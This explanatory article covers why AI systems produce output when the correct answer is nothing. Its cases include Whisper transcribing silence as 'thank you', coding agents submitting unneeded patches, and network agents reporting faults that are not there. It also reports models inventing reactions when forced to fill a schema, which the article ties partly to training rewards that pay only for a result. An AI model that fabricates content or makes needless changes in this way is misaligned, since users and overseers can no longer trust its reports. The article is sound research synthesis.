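# Training AI systems to recognize when the correct output is nothing

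## What does it mean for "nothing" to be the correct output?

Developers build most AI systems to produce content, such as a transcript, an answer, a diagnosis, or a piece of code. But when a recording contains no speech or a search has no matching document, the correct response is a *null output*, an empty output that the system gives as its answer. Models trained mostly on examples with non-empty outputs tend to produce something anyway, and careless attempts to correct this can make them return nothing when a user needs a reply.

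The simplest case is in speech recognition, where the correct transcript of a clip without speech is empty. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave recordings without speech to Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. The text it produced most often was "thank you", followed by "thanks for watching".

In search, the null output is an empty result set. For *Knowing When You Don't Know*, Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023) collected questions in 18 languages and had native speakers judge whether the Wikipedia passages that a search engine returned contained the answer. One question was what the AC button on a calculator stands for. The search found the article on calculators, which did not explain the button. Although the question has an answer ("all clear"), a system whose job is to pick out the passages that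 contain it should return none of these.

Nothing can also be the correct output when an alert needs no repair. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, programs in which a language model chooses and runs tools, on helpdesk tickets about emulated computer networks. In ticket #7071, users at one site ask for a fix because their gateway, the address through which their machines reach the rest of the network, drops out for a few seconds at random. The researchers had already checked that a machine at that site reaches the gateway with no lost packets and that the router's connection is stable. The correct output is therefore a diagnosis of "no anomaly" and no repair. The agent may well write a paragraph to explain this, but its list of faults and its list of things to change must both be empty.

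Software maintenance has a case much like that ticket, the report of a bug that somebody has already fixed. The correct output is an empty patch, meaning no changes to the code. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents submit one.

### What a null output is not

A system that returns no transcript, search results or patch has not produced a null output if it lacked the knowledge to answer, refused on safety grounds, stopped to ask a question, or crashed.

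Researchers usually group several of these under *abstention*. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2025), a survey of the subject, defines abstention as a language model's refusal to provide an answer and examines it from three perspectives: the query, the model and human values. The query may be ambiguous or have an answer nobody could know, the model may have too little confidence in its response, or the response may do harm. The survey turns these into three scores between 0 and 1: the answerability of the query, *a*(*x*); the model's confidence in a candidate response *y*, *c*(*x*, *y*); and the alignment of query and response with human values, *h*(*x*, *y*). The system abstains if any score is 0 and returns *y* if all are 1. The designer chooses a rule for the cases in between.

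Under this scheme, the request to transcribe the silent clip is answerable, a good recognizer can be confident that nobody speaks, and an empty transcript harms no one. All three scores are 1, so the system should return its response, which is empty. A null output is therefore an answer under these definitions. From here on, abstention means declining to answer or act because the system cannot or should not do so.

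A model may abstain because of its own limits, as when it says "I don't know", or because of human values, as when it refuses a request on safety grounds. When it asks a clarifying question, the query is usually missing information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner whose dog has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and who asks how much to give the dog without mentioning its weight. There is a correct, nonzero dose, but the system needs the dog's weight to calculate it.

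Crashes and timeouts are also different, since a program that fails before it finishes has given no answer. Software can often distinguish these cases with a status field. *Stop reasons and fallback*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, lists separate codes for responses that end normally, refusals, and responses cut off at the length limit, while a request that fails outright returns an error. A normal ending rules out a crash, but it does not establish that there was nothing to say. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes ends its turn normally with an empty response because of how they structured the conversation, for instance by adding text straight after a tool's result.

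### A claim about the world

A null output and "I don't know" mean different things, as ticket #7071 shows. "There is no fault" is a claim about the network, which anyone can check by sending packets to the gateway. It is true of the network that the researchers set up, but would have been false if they had first pulled out a cable. If the agent's own connection fails and it cannot test anything, "I cannot tell" is a correct report whether or not the gateway is working, because it describes only the agent's situation. An engineer who trusts "there is no fault" can close the ticket, but one who reads "I cannot tell" still has to check the network.

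Medicine has long had to take this seriously, because misreading a blank allergy list can kill a patient. A doctor about to prescribe penicillin would see the same blank space whether the patient has no known allergies or nobody has asked. HL7's *List Empty Reasons*, part of a standard for exchanging health records, has six codes for why a list is empty. "Nil known" means that a clinician has judged, after reasonable investigation, that there are no known items. The definition adds that this is a positive statement by a clinical user, and that a computer should not assert it by default when it lacks other information. "Not asked" means that nobody has investigated, and "unavailable" covers cases such as an unconscious patient. The other three codes are for lists that somebody has withheld, not yet started or closed.

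Many abstention benchmarks do not distinguish between the two claims. Thakur and colleagues instruct a model to reply "I don't know" when no passage answers the question, though a model that has read all the passages and found no answer does know what it was asked to determine. Kirichenko and colleagues pool six scenarios, including false premises, missing context and questions whose answers nobody knows, and count any response that doesn't answer directly as an abstention. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images and other evidence, uses a single "abstain" label both for questions with no valid answer and for questions with several equally defensible ones.

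Benchmarks also use conflicting labels. Gloaguen and colleagues call an empty patch "abstention", so an agent that changed nothing and stopped silently would pass their test. It would fail *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which requires an explicit refusal or a request for clarification.

There is some evidence that pooling different kinds of abstention into one score matters in practice. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to attribute each failure to answer either to a defect in the question or to their own limits. On questions that demand a lot of factual knowledge, one small model, Qwen3-8B, scored 69.8 out of 100 at recognizing defective questions but 4.0 at recognizing its own limits. (The score, F1, combines how often a label is right with how many of the relevant cases it catches.) A single abstention score would have hidden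 this difference. Even the two separate categories don't cover the null output, because both are reasons for failing to reach an answer. A good abstention score is therefore weak evidence that a system can correctly find nothing in an input.

### How a model produces nothing

A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. Multiplying them along the sequence gives the probability of a whole output:

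*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

Here *x* is the input and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of the output. The vocabulary includes an *end token*, which the model produces to stop. If the end token comes first, the output is empty, so the probability of an empty output is the probability of the end token at the first step.

Suppose that for a silent clip the model gives a probability of 0.30 to the end token and 0.25 to "thank", and spreads the other 0.45 thinly over thousands of tokens. A program that always picks the most likely token will return nothing, while one that samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities will write something 70% of the time. Training can make silence more likely only by making words less likely, because the probabilities must sum to one.

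The *training target* is the output that a training example presents as correct. For the silent clip, that is the end token alone. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers take a model already trained on a large body of data and train it further on pairs of inputs and targets to raise the probability of each target. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the target token. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) describes cross-entropy as the loss used in Whisper's original training as well. When the end token has a probability of 0.30, the loss on the silent clip is about 1.20. If training raises that probability to 0.90, the loss falls to about 0.11.

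*Reinforcement learning* does not require a target output. The model produces an output, a scoring rule assigns it a number called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A lot therefore depends on how the rule scores an empty output. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common training and grading procedures reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, because a guess is sometimes right while "I don't know" gets no credit. This argument applies only partly to null outputs, because an empty output can get full marks if the grader's reference is an empty transcript. The problem arises when no task in the training set has an empty reference, or when the scoring rule cannot give credit for an empty output.

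A system can also use a *decision threshold*. It estimates the probability that nothing is the correct output and returns nothing whenever the estimate passes a fixed value. Whisper has such a threshold for the probability that a segment contains no speech, and *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) leaves it at the default of 0.6.

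### Two ways of being wrong

Take 1,000 inputs, and suppose that for 100 of them the correct output is nothing. That proportion, 10%, is the *base rate* of empty cases. An imaginary system might do as follows:

| | System produces something | System produces nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing is correct (100 inputs)** | 40: false output | 60: correct |
| **Something is correct (900 inputs)** | 873: correct, if the content is right | 27: false silence |

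A *false output* occurs when the system produces something but should have produced nothing, such as transcribing a silent clip as "thank you". A *false silence* occurs when the system produces nothing but an output was needed, such as returning a blank transcript for a real sentence. The table leaves out a third kind of error, where an output was needed but has the wrong content. Assuming all 873 outputs have the right content, the system gets 933 of 1,000 inputs right, or 93.3%.

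By comparison, a system that always returns something gets all 100 empty cases wrong, so it scores at most 90%, even if it gets the other 900 right. A system that always returns nothing gets only the 100 empty cases right and scores 10%. This score is the *do-nothing baseline*, and it depends entirely on the base rate of empty cases. If 900 of the thousand cases were empty, it would be 90%.

A system with no ability to recognize an empty case can therefore score 90%. Even a higher score shows little about which kind of error a system makes. A second imaginary system, with no false outputs and 67 false silences, also scores 93.3%, but it withholds more than twice as many needed outputs as the system in the table. Separate rates for the two kinds of error show the difference. The system in the table has a false output rate of 40% (40 of the 100 empty cases) and a false silence rate of 3% (27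 of the other 900). For the second system, the rates are 0% and about 7.4%.

Real models err in both directions. Thakur and colleagues measure the same two rates for search passages, calling them "hallucination rate" and "error rate". LLAMA-2 and Orca-2, language models from 2023, had false output rates above 88%. Models from the Mistral and LLAMA-3 families produced fewer false outputs but missed an answer that was present in up to 74.9% of cases.

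A test set can only reveal whether a system produces output when it shouldn't if it includes cases where the correct output is nothing. Tseng and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks for network troubleshooting put a fault in every scenario, so they could not reward the answer "nothing is wrong". All three agents they tested did very well on accurate tickets about real faults, but when the network was healthy and the ticket was mistaken, they reported a fault in 11% to 24% of cases.

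Moving a decision threshold usually reduces one error and increases the other. If the system in the table needed less evidence before it returned nothing, some of its 40 false outputs would become correct silences, and some of its 873 good outputs would become false silences. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each error does. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents sort security alerts into real attacks and harmless activity, a false alarm wastes an analyst's time but does no direct harm to security, while a false silence means the agent dismissed a real attack.

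## Why do models trained on non-empty outputs always produce something?

Ordinary training tends to produce systems that give an output even when the correct output is nothing. The causes lie in the loss, the labels, data collection, the rewards and the output format, and several can affect the same system.

### No empty targets

In supervised training, the cross-entropy loss has one term for each token of the target. Whether the output is empty depends only on the first token, so the term that matters is

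loss₁ = −log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*)

To get these probabilities, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. Training then moves every score in the direction that reduces the loss. For the end token's score at the first step, *z*, the slope of the loss is

∂loss₁/∂*z* = *p*(end | *x*) − 1 for an empty target, and *p*(end | *x*) for any other target.

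Suppose the model gives the end token a probability of 0.30 at the start of the output. On a *null example*, a training example whose correct output is empty, the slope of the loss with respect to the end token's score is −0.70, so training raises the score. On any other example the slope is 0.30, so training lowers it. If the training set has no null examples, every example lowers the score. The slope then always equals the probability, so the score falls more slowly as the probability shrinks, and the probability approaches zero without reaching it.

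The same weights produce the scores for every input, so training that lowers the end token's score in the first position on every training input may also lower it on a silent clip, even though the clip is unlike anything the model trained on. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on eight datasets, mostly of images, and tested them on inputs less and less like the training data. The predictions drifted towards a constant, often close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the input. With cross-entropy, the best such prediction is the frequency of each label in the training data. If a speech recognizer behaves the same way, it will open its transcript of a silent clip with whatever words usually open a transcript, because the end token never came first in training.

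Applying this to generated text goes beyond the experiments, in which the networks predicted labels or numbers. There were also exceptions, such as inputs altered to fool the network. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) comes closer to generated text by comparing language models whose fine-tuning differed only in the responses attached to unfamiliar examples. As test questions became less familiar, each model fell back on the responses that its own training had attached to such examples.

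### Wrong labels on silent clips

Null examples do not help if most of them have the wrong label. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 silent clips from captioned videos. On 900 of them the caption is "thanks for watching", and only 100 have an empty label. The model cannot tell the two groups apart, so it gives every clip the same probability of silence, *s*, and puts the rest on the caption. Its average loss is

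−0.1 log *s* − 0.9 log(1 − *s*)

The loss is lowest when 0.1/*s* = 0.9/(1 − *s*), so *s* = 0.1 and the loss is about 0.33. A model that correctly favored silence, with *s* = 0.9, would have a loss of about 2.08, so training would move it away from the right answer.

*Greedy decoding*, which always picks the most likely token, will print the caption on all 1,000 clips, including the 100 with correct labels. A larger model or longer training would not change this, because 0.1 is an accurate estimate of how often the labels are empty. The developer would have to make empty labels the majority, either by correcting 401 of the captions or by adding 801 clips with empty labels.

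It also matters that the wrong captions are identical. If the 900 clips had 900 different captions, each starting with a different word, each of those words would get a probability of 0.001. The end token's probability of 0.1 would then be the highest, and greedy decoding would return nothing. Whisper's false outputs are repetitive in this way. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) lists stock phrases that recur in its transcripts of audio that doesn't contain them, including "thank you for watching" and its Malay equivalent.

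### Datasets that leave out the empty cases

Most datasets have few null examples because the usual ways of cleaning data remove them. Builders of speech corpora, for example, cut recordings into clips where somebody is talking and discard the rest. Zolkepli found that Whisper hallucinated on 0.41% of clips from one such corpus, compared with 54.70% from an uncut one.

Developers also lose null examples when they train a new recognizer on *pseudo-labels*, which are transcripts produced by an older recognizer. Distil-Whisper's developers kept only the Whisper transcripts that did well on a simple measure of word errors, and NVIDIA filtered suspected hallucinations out of its Granary corpus. Zolkepli accepts that such filters make the corpus cleaner, but points out that they delete the examples that show the failure. When Whisper writes "thank you for watching" over music, the filter removes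 both the caption and the clip. Replacing the caption with an empty label would have made the clip a null example.

*Swedish Whispers; Leveraging a Massive Speech Corpus for Swedish Speech Recognition* (2025) describes a pipeline that would have filtered out every clip without speech, so the team added 100 hours of such clips. The paper gives a shortage of these clips as one possible reason Whisper invents text.

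Search data has the same gap if its builders drop every query without a relevant document, because a model trained on the rest never sees a query that should return nothing. The selection rules for coding tasks can be even stricter. Gloaguen and colleagues report that the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test set, come only from merged pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that resolved a reported issue and changed a test file. At least one test also had to fail before the change and pass after it. An empty patch leaves that test failing, so it is wrong on every task. Training tasks selected by the same rules would include no null examples.

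### Rewards that pay only for a result

The rewards in reinforcement learning can have the same effect as a dataset without null examples. Suppose a coding agent gets a reward of 1 if the failing test passes after its patch and 0 otherwise. If 20% of its attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.2, while an empty patch always gets 0. Many training methods make an output more likely when its reward is above average and less likely when it is below, so each empty patch the agent tries makes the next one less likely.

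Adding tasks where somebody has already fixed the bug would not be enough if the grader only runs the tests. Those tests pass before the agent starts, so an empty patch and a pointless edit that breaks nothing both get full marks, and the reward does not favor the empty patch. The reward also has to depend on whether the agent changed code that was already correct.

Gloaguen and colleagues think *action bias*, the tendency to act or edit even when doing nothing is correct, probably comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that require a change. Their group, the ETH SRI Lab in Zurich, argues on its blog that models have been "rewarded for producing patches, not for concluding that none are required". The evidence is indirect, because the researchers tested finished models and did not retrain any with a different reward. However, agents left correct code alone more often when the prompt presented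 "no change" as an acceptable result, which fits this explanation.

More direct evidence about abstention comes from a comparison of two reward functions in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. On unfamiliar inputs, one led to random guesses and the other to abstaining. A scheme that Kang and colleagues used for classifiers shows how this can happen. A correct label scores 1, a wrong one scores −4 and abstaining scores 0. With ten equally common labels, a blind guess scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so abstaining is the better default. If wrong labels scored 0, a blind guess would average 0.1 and guessing would be better, which is the problem Kalai and colleagues see in common grading procedures. A reward function that never gives points for a null output discourages it in the same way.

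### Output formats with no room for nothing

Some systems have to return something, whatever the model has learned. A search engine that always shows the ten highest-ranked documents will show ten even if the model gives every document a relevance score close to zero. Developers often make a model fill in a *schema*, a list of named fields with the kind of value each may hold, so that other software can read the output. Required fields in a schema can also prevent the model from returning nothing.

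In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) measured this effect by varying only the format of the answer. One set of inputs consisted of social media posts that showed their like and reply counts but not the text of any reply. Usman asked 13 models how people were reacting. Depending on the condition, the models wrote a few sentences, filled in a schema where every field allowed an *escape value* such as "insufficient evidence", or filled in a schema with required fields and no escape value. Most of these cases call for abstaining rather than reporting that there were no reactions, since the people who replied presumably had opinions. The experiment is still useful here because a model that has nothing to report also has no way to say so in a form with required fields and no escape value.

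The table shows how often five of the models made up a reaction.

| Model | Free text | Schema with escape value | Schema with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 gives the clearest evidence that the format can be the cause. It made up a reaction in all 40 trials with required fields, but almost never in free text and never when it had an escape value. The evidence from the nine smaller, open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) is weaker. They all made up reactions 100% of the time with required fields, but they also did so in 65% to 100% of their free-text answers, so the format made an existing problem worse.

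Claude Haiku scored 0% with required fields, but in every trial it wrote a prose explanation instead of following the schema, which the receiving software would treat as a crash. Claude Opus did this in 39 of 53 trials.

The type of field also matters. A second set of inputs consisted of support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list and supply a representative quote. It made up a mood in all 20 trials but never made up a quote, because it could write "no quote available" in a text field. When the tickets included a transcript, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so trouble with the form alone does not explain the failures.

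An escape value does not always help. Usman also tested five open-weight models with software that blocks any token the schema does not allow, so they could not refuse in prose. In 40 trials each, none of them used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the sample reaction. Two of them used it, 12 times in all, for a fourth field about how controversial the post was. The models could therefore produce the escape value, so their habit of filling fields must come at least partly from training. The inputs were synthetic, in English and from only two domains, so the exact rates may not carry over to other forms.

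Some instructions explicitly ask for invented values. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting information from images, instructs models to fill a required field even when the information is missing. They should use the schema's default if it has one, or else the first option on the list, and for text they should write hash characters. They may leave a text field null only if the schema allows it. A row of hashes looks like a placeholder, but if a receipt does not show how the customer paid and the first option is "cash", the output will be "cash", and readers can't tell that the payment method was missing from the receipt.

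### Translation models that prefer silence

The likelihood argument implies that a translation model should almost never return an empty translation, because its training data pairs every sentence with some text. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that this depends on how one chooses the output.

Stahlberg and Byrne trained a model to translate English into German and tested it on 2,169 sentences. Greedy decoding never returned an empty translation. Neither did *beam search*, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at each step (here, ten). Both methods can miss the most probable translation, so the researchers wrote an exact search that always finds it. Each added token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so the search can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than a finished one.

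For 51.8% of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, compared with 30.3 for beam search. In three other translation models, the rate of empty translations ranged from 25.8% to 47.7%.

Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, looked for the cause. They had removed every empty sentence from their training data, so the model could not have copied the behavior from examples. One cause was *label smoothing*, a common technique to stop models from becoming overconfident. It replaces the usual loss for each token with

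−(1 − *ε*) log *p*(correct token) − *ε*/(*V* − 1) × (sum of log *p* over all other tokens)

where *V* is the size of the vocabulary and *ε* is a small number, here 0.1. The loss is now lowest when the correct token has a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. That costs little for one token, but over 20 tokens it multiplies the probability of a correct translation by 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. An empty translation has only one token, so it avoids the accumulated penalty.

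Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a 20-word translation from German into English, using the average log probabilities they measured:

| | 20-word translation | Empty translation |
|---|---|---|
| **Without label smoothing** | −8.0 (about 1 in 3,000) | −8.94 (about 1 in 7,600) |
| **With label smoothing** | −10.2 (about 1 in 27,000) | −9.41 (about 1 in 12,000) |

Label smoothing made the empty translation slightly less probable, but it lowered the full translation's probability by more. Even without label smoothing, the full translation would become less probable than the empty one at about 23 words, since each word lowers its log-probability by 0.40 on average. This fits Stahlberg and Byrne's finding that the most probable translation was empty for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens.

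Greedy decoding hides the problem because it compares the end token only with other first tokens, and a token with a probability of 1 in 12,000 won't be chosen. A beam of ten will almost always drop it at that step too. When Shi and colleagues widened the beam to 512, about half of the translations between English and German were empty.

Label smoothing cannot be the whole explanation, because 43% of the German-to-English translations were still empty without it. Shi and colleagues traced much of the rest to the end token. Every training sentence finishes with the same end token, so training has to give it a high score at the end of each sentence and a low one everywhere else. The model computes those scores from one set of numbers representing the token, and some of the high score carries over to the first position. In the model with label smoothing, the end token was nearly 4,000 times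 as probable in the first position as the least likely word, though neither should have had any chance of appearing there.

To test this, they gave sentences of each length their own end token. The token for 20-word sentences never has to score highly after three words, and no training sentence used the token for length zero. The share of empty German-to-English translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. The new tokens were also exempt from label smoothing, so the experiment changed two things, but turning off label smoothing altogether had helped far less. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) supports both parts of the explanation. Label smoothing usually made the empty string score higher than the beam search result more often, while models that can give a token a probability of exactly zero had the problem much less.

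Larger language models show a similar pattern. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) used exact search to find that the most probable output of LLaMA-7B, a general language model, was empty for 70.7% of prompts. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned on examples with full responses. Fine-tuning without empty targets seems to make empty outputs less likely, as the likelihood argument predicts.

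Yoshida and colleagues also show that rare errors in the training data could make an empty output the most probable one, even in a perfectly trained model. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, a bad output that appears once in a trillion examples is more probable than any of them. This is the reverse of the stock caption problem, because the correct outputs vary and the wrong one is always the same. An empty output can also be the most probable one without such errors, as it was in the models that Shi and colleagues trained with no empty targets.

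All these empty translations are wrong, and they are most common for the sentences with the most to translate. A high probability for an empty output is therefore poor evidence that the correct output is nothing. The likelihood argument holds for the first token, which is enough to explain why greedy decoding always produces text. But a different search method can make the same weights produce nothing half the time.

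Decoding software can also rule out an empty output directly. In a copy of Whisper's decoding code posted by the user maxmax20160403, *sovits5.0 / whisper /decoding.py*, a default setting called "suppress_blank" gives the end token a score of minus infinity at the first step. The Transformers library has a similar default, according to documentation quoted in the forum thread *When using Whisper, pipeline notifies that generation_config default values have been modified*. In the posted code, Whisper can still return an empty transcript when it writes timestamps, because the end token may follow the first timestamp. Without timestamps, it has to write at least one other token, so a developer could fine-tune it on perfectly labeled silent clips and still get text from every one, unless the separate no-speech threshold discards it.

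## Why does speech recognition write sentences over silence?

OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, is the best-studied model that produces text when the correct output is nothing. It is still heavily used. Zolkepli puts downloads of its large-v3 version at about 4.6 million a month, compared with 568,000 for the nearest open rival.

Whisper's developers included some silent examples in its training data, so a lack of them can't fully explain its behavior. The problem comes partly from the target they gave those examples and partly from how the decoding software uses the result.

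### The no-speech token

For *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet and the accompanying transcripts. They cut the audio into 30-second windows and paired each window with the part of the transcript that fell inside it. The model's *encoder* turns the sound into a series of numerical vectors, and its *decoder* uses these vectors to write the transcript one token at a time.

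Each of Whisper's training targets starts with a few markers before the words. One identifies the language, out of 99, and the next specifies whether to transcribe or translate. For audio windows without speech, which the researchers included at a reduced rate, a *no-speech token* replaces the language marker. Whisper therefore learned to label silence, which isn't quite the same as learning to write an empty transcript.

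The decoding software never lets the model output the no-speech token. In the copy of the code that maxmax20160403 posted, the program records the token's probability at the start and then bars it from the transcript. The program also supplies the language marker. If the user hasn't chosen a language, it picks the most likely of the 99, even when the clip is silent. The decoder then has to continue from markers that preceded transcripts in training, which may be one reason it keeps writing.

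What Whisper learned about silence can still affect the result through the recorded probability. Radford and colleagues found that this number alone did not reliably identify windows without speech, so they combined it with a measure of the decoder's confidence in its text. By default, the software discards a window's text only if

*p*(no speech) > 0.6 and the average log-probability of the tokens < −1

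An average log-probability of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.37. The second condition keeps real speech when the no-speech probability is wrong, but it also keeps invented text that Whisper is confident in. Suppose Whisper gives a silent window a no-speech probability of 0.9, then writes "thanks for watching" with a probability of 0.6 for every token. The average log-probability is −0.51, which is above −1, so the software keeps the sentence. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that false outputs often pass both tests, with high confidence in the text and an unexpectedly low no-speech probability.

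Some services still use these settings, including Cloudflare's hosted Whisper, which has the same defaults of 0.6 and −1. However, Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program for running models on servers, has no setting for either threshold. The same weights can therefore return a blank transcript on one service and a sentence on another.

### A decoder that can write without hearing anything

Radford and colleagues call Whisper's decoder an "audio-conditional language model" and suspect that it accounts for part of the system's robustness. If a cough covers one word, the decoder can often predict it from the rest of the sentence. But when a window contains no words, the same ability can produce a fluent sentence anyway, because the decoder has only the patterns of its training transcripts to draw on.

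The paper describes a smaller version of this problem. Many training transcripts named the speaker, which is rarely possible to tell from 30 seconds of audio. Early versions of Whisper made up plausible names that were almost always wrong. Briefly fine-tuning the model on transcripts without speaker names stopped this.

An error can also spread through a long recording, because the software usually gives the decoder the previous window's text as context. If that text is an invented sentence, the decoder continues from it.

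Beam search led the translation models to produce empty outputs, but it does not have this effect on Whisper. When Barański and colleagues tested speech with other sounds added, they found signs of invented text in 19.5% of transcripts with a beam size of one and 28.2% with a beam size of five. Whisper may differ from the translation models because its decoding code ranks candidates by log-probability divided by length, so an empty transcript gains little from being short.

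### What Whisper writes when nobody speaks

For their main experiment, Barański and colleagues collected 301,317 files without speech. Most came from AudioSet, a large collection of YouTube clips. They removed every file whose tags suggested a human voice. They also removed all music, because the tags did not reliably separate songs from instrumentals. They added noise and pure silence. Whisper large-v3 wrote words or numbers for 40.3% of the files.

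"Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of these hallucinations, and the ten most common outputs made up just over half. Almost 40,000 texts appeared only once, and together they accounted for about a third of the total.

To see whether the length of a clip mattered, the researchers took 200 of the files and cut or repeated them to fixed lengths.

| Clip length | Clips with false text | Share of false texts among the 30 most common |
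|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.5% | 76.7% |
| 1 second | 52.1% | 84.2% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% | 47.1% |
| 20 seconds | 27.4% | 47.5% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% | 84.6% |

This sample produced false text unusually often at its original length, so its rates do not apply to silence in general, but comparing lengths is still informative. The same sounds produced text more than five times as often at 30 seconds as at 10, and very short clips also produced it often. When a shortened or lengthened clip did produce text, that text matched the original file's less than a third of the time. Most of the outputs therefore can't be simple mishearings of a particular sound, although some, such as "meow", are closer to that.

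The researchers also took 80 speech recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly and added other sounds before or after the speech. One second of added sound caused almost no detectable hallucinations, but 30 seconds caused them in 44.5% of the transcripts. Pure silence had nearly as much effect as other sounds (17.1% compared with 21.1%, averaged over different lengths). These counts include only repeated text and phrases from a list, so they miss other invented text.

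Other researchers report different rates because they use different audio and settings and don't all count the same things. Zolkepli found that large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room noise and 97.0% of 600 music clips.

### Traces of video captions

Many of the stock phrases clearly come from online video. Barański and colleagues found "subtitles by the amara org community", which credits a group of subtitlers, and "hello everyone welcome to my channel".

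Whisper invents different sentences in other languages. Healy's *The Sound of Silence* collects examples from a discussion among Whisper's users. In Arabic, complete silence produced a credit to a translator named Nancy Qunqar. In German, one user got a subtitling credit for the broadcaster ZDF, and in Romanian the transcript ended with a request for viewers to like and subscribe.

One of the users suggested that the cause is the credit subtitlers often add at the end of a video, where the soundtrack has only music, applause or silence. Whisper's developers paired each window of audio with the captions inside it, so such a window would have the credit as its target instead of the no-speech token. Radford and colleagues filtered their data and found many badly aligned transcripts when they inspected it, but they had 680,000 hours to clean.

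This explanation fits the phrases well, though nobody in these studies traced an output back to specific training examples. It is also consistent with how wrong labels affect training, since a credit that is the same in thousands of videos can become the most likely transcript of silence. It accounts less well for the texts that appeared only once, which probably came from a decoder that has learned to write fluent text whatever the audio.

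### Harm to speakers who pause

In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank through Whisper, as Zolkepli reports. AphasiaBank collects recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were explicitly harmful because they described violence, made up associations or implied false authority.

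That is roughly 130 transcripts, of which about 50 contained harmful text. The rate is far lower than for files without any speech, as one would expect when most of the audio is speech. Errors were more common for people with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia, so Whisper was less reliable for some of the people who already had difficulty making themselves understood.

### Removing the silence or the sentence

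Zolkepli and the Calm-Whisper project reduce these errors by retraining Whisper on empty transcripts. Developers can also reduce them without this retraining, for example by removing the silence before Whisper receives the recording. They can find the silence with a *voice activity detector*, a separate model that detects which parts of a recording contain speech.

Silero VAD is a common speech activity detector. According to the manual page *speech activity detection with Silero VAD*, it splits the sound into 32-millisecond frames and estimates the probability that each contains speech. A speech segment starts when the probability rises above a threshold, and ends only when the probability has stayed below a second threshold, 0.15 lower, for a minimum time. If the main threshold is 0.5, a brief drop to 0.4 doesn't end the segment, because the second threshold is 0.35.

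Some commercial services offer a cruder filter. AssemblyAI's *Speech Threshold* setting returns an error message instead of text if the proportion of speech in a file is below a level the developer chooses. A high level would also reject a long recording that contains one important sentence.

Another option is to delete false text afterwards. Barański and colleagues first removed repetitions, then searched each transcript for phrases on a blocklist, which they call a "bag of hallucinations". A phrase was listed if Whisper produced it more than four times over non-speech audio and it was rare in English according to a separate language model. The rarity requirement keeps the software from deleting ordinary speech, but it also excludes "thank you", the most common hallucination, from the list.

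They compared the methods on speech with non-speech sounds added before it, after it or both. The measure was *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. It can exceed 100% if the system adds enough words. These are the results when the added sounds did not overlap the speech:

| Method | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| No processing | 104.8% |
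| Beam size of 1 | 107.2% |
| WebRTC voice activity detector | 68.3% |
| Whisper's option to skip silences, set to 20 seconds | 39.8% |
| Removing repetitions and blocklisted phrases | 17.1% |
| Silero voice activity detector | 8.0% |
| Silero, then removing repetitions and blocklisted phrases | 6.5% |

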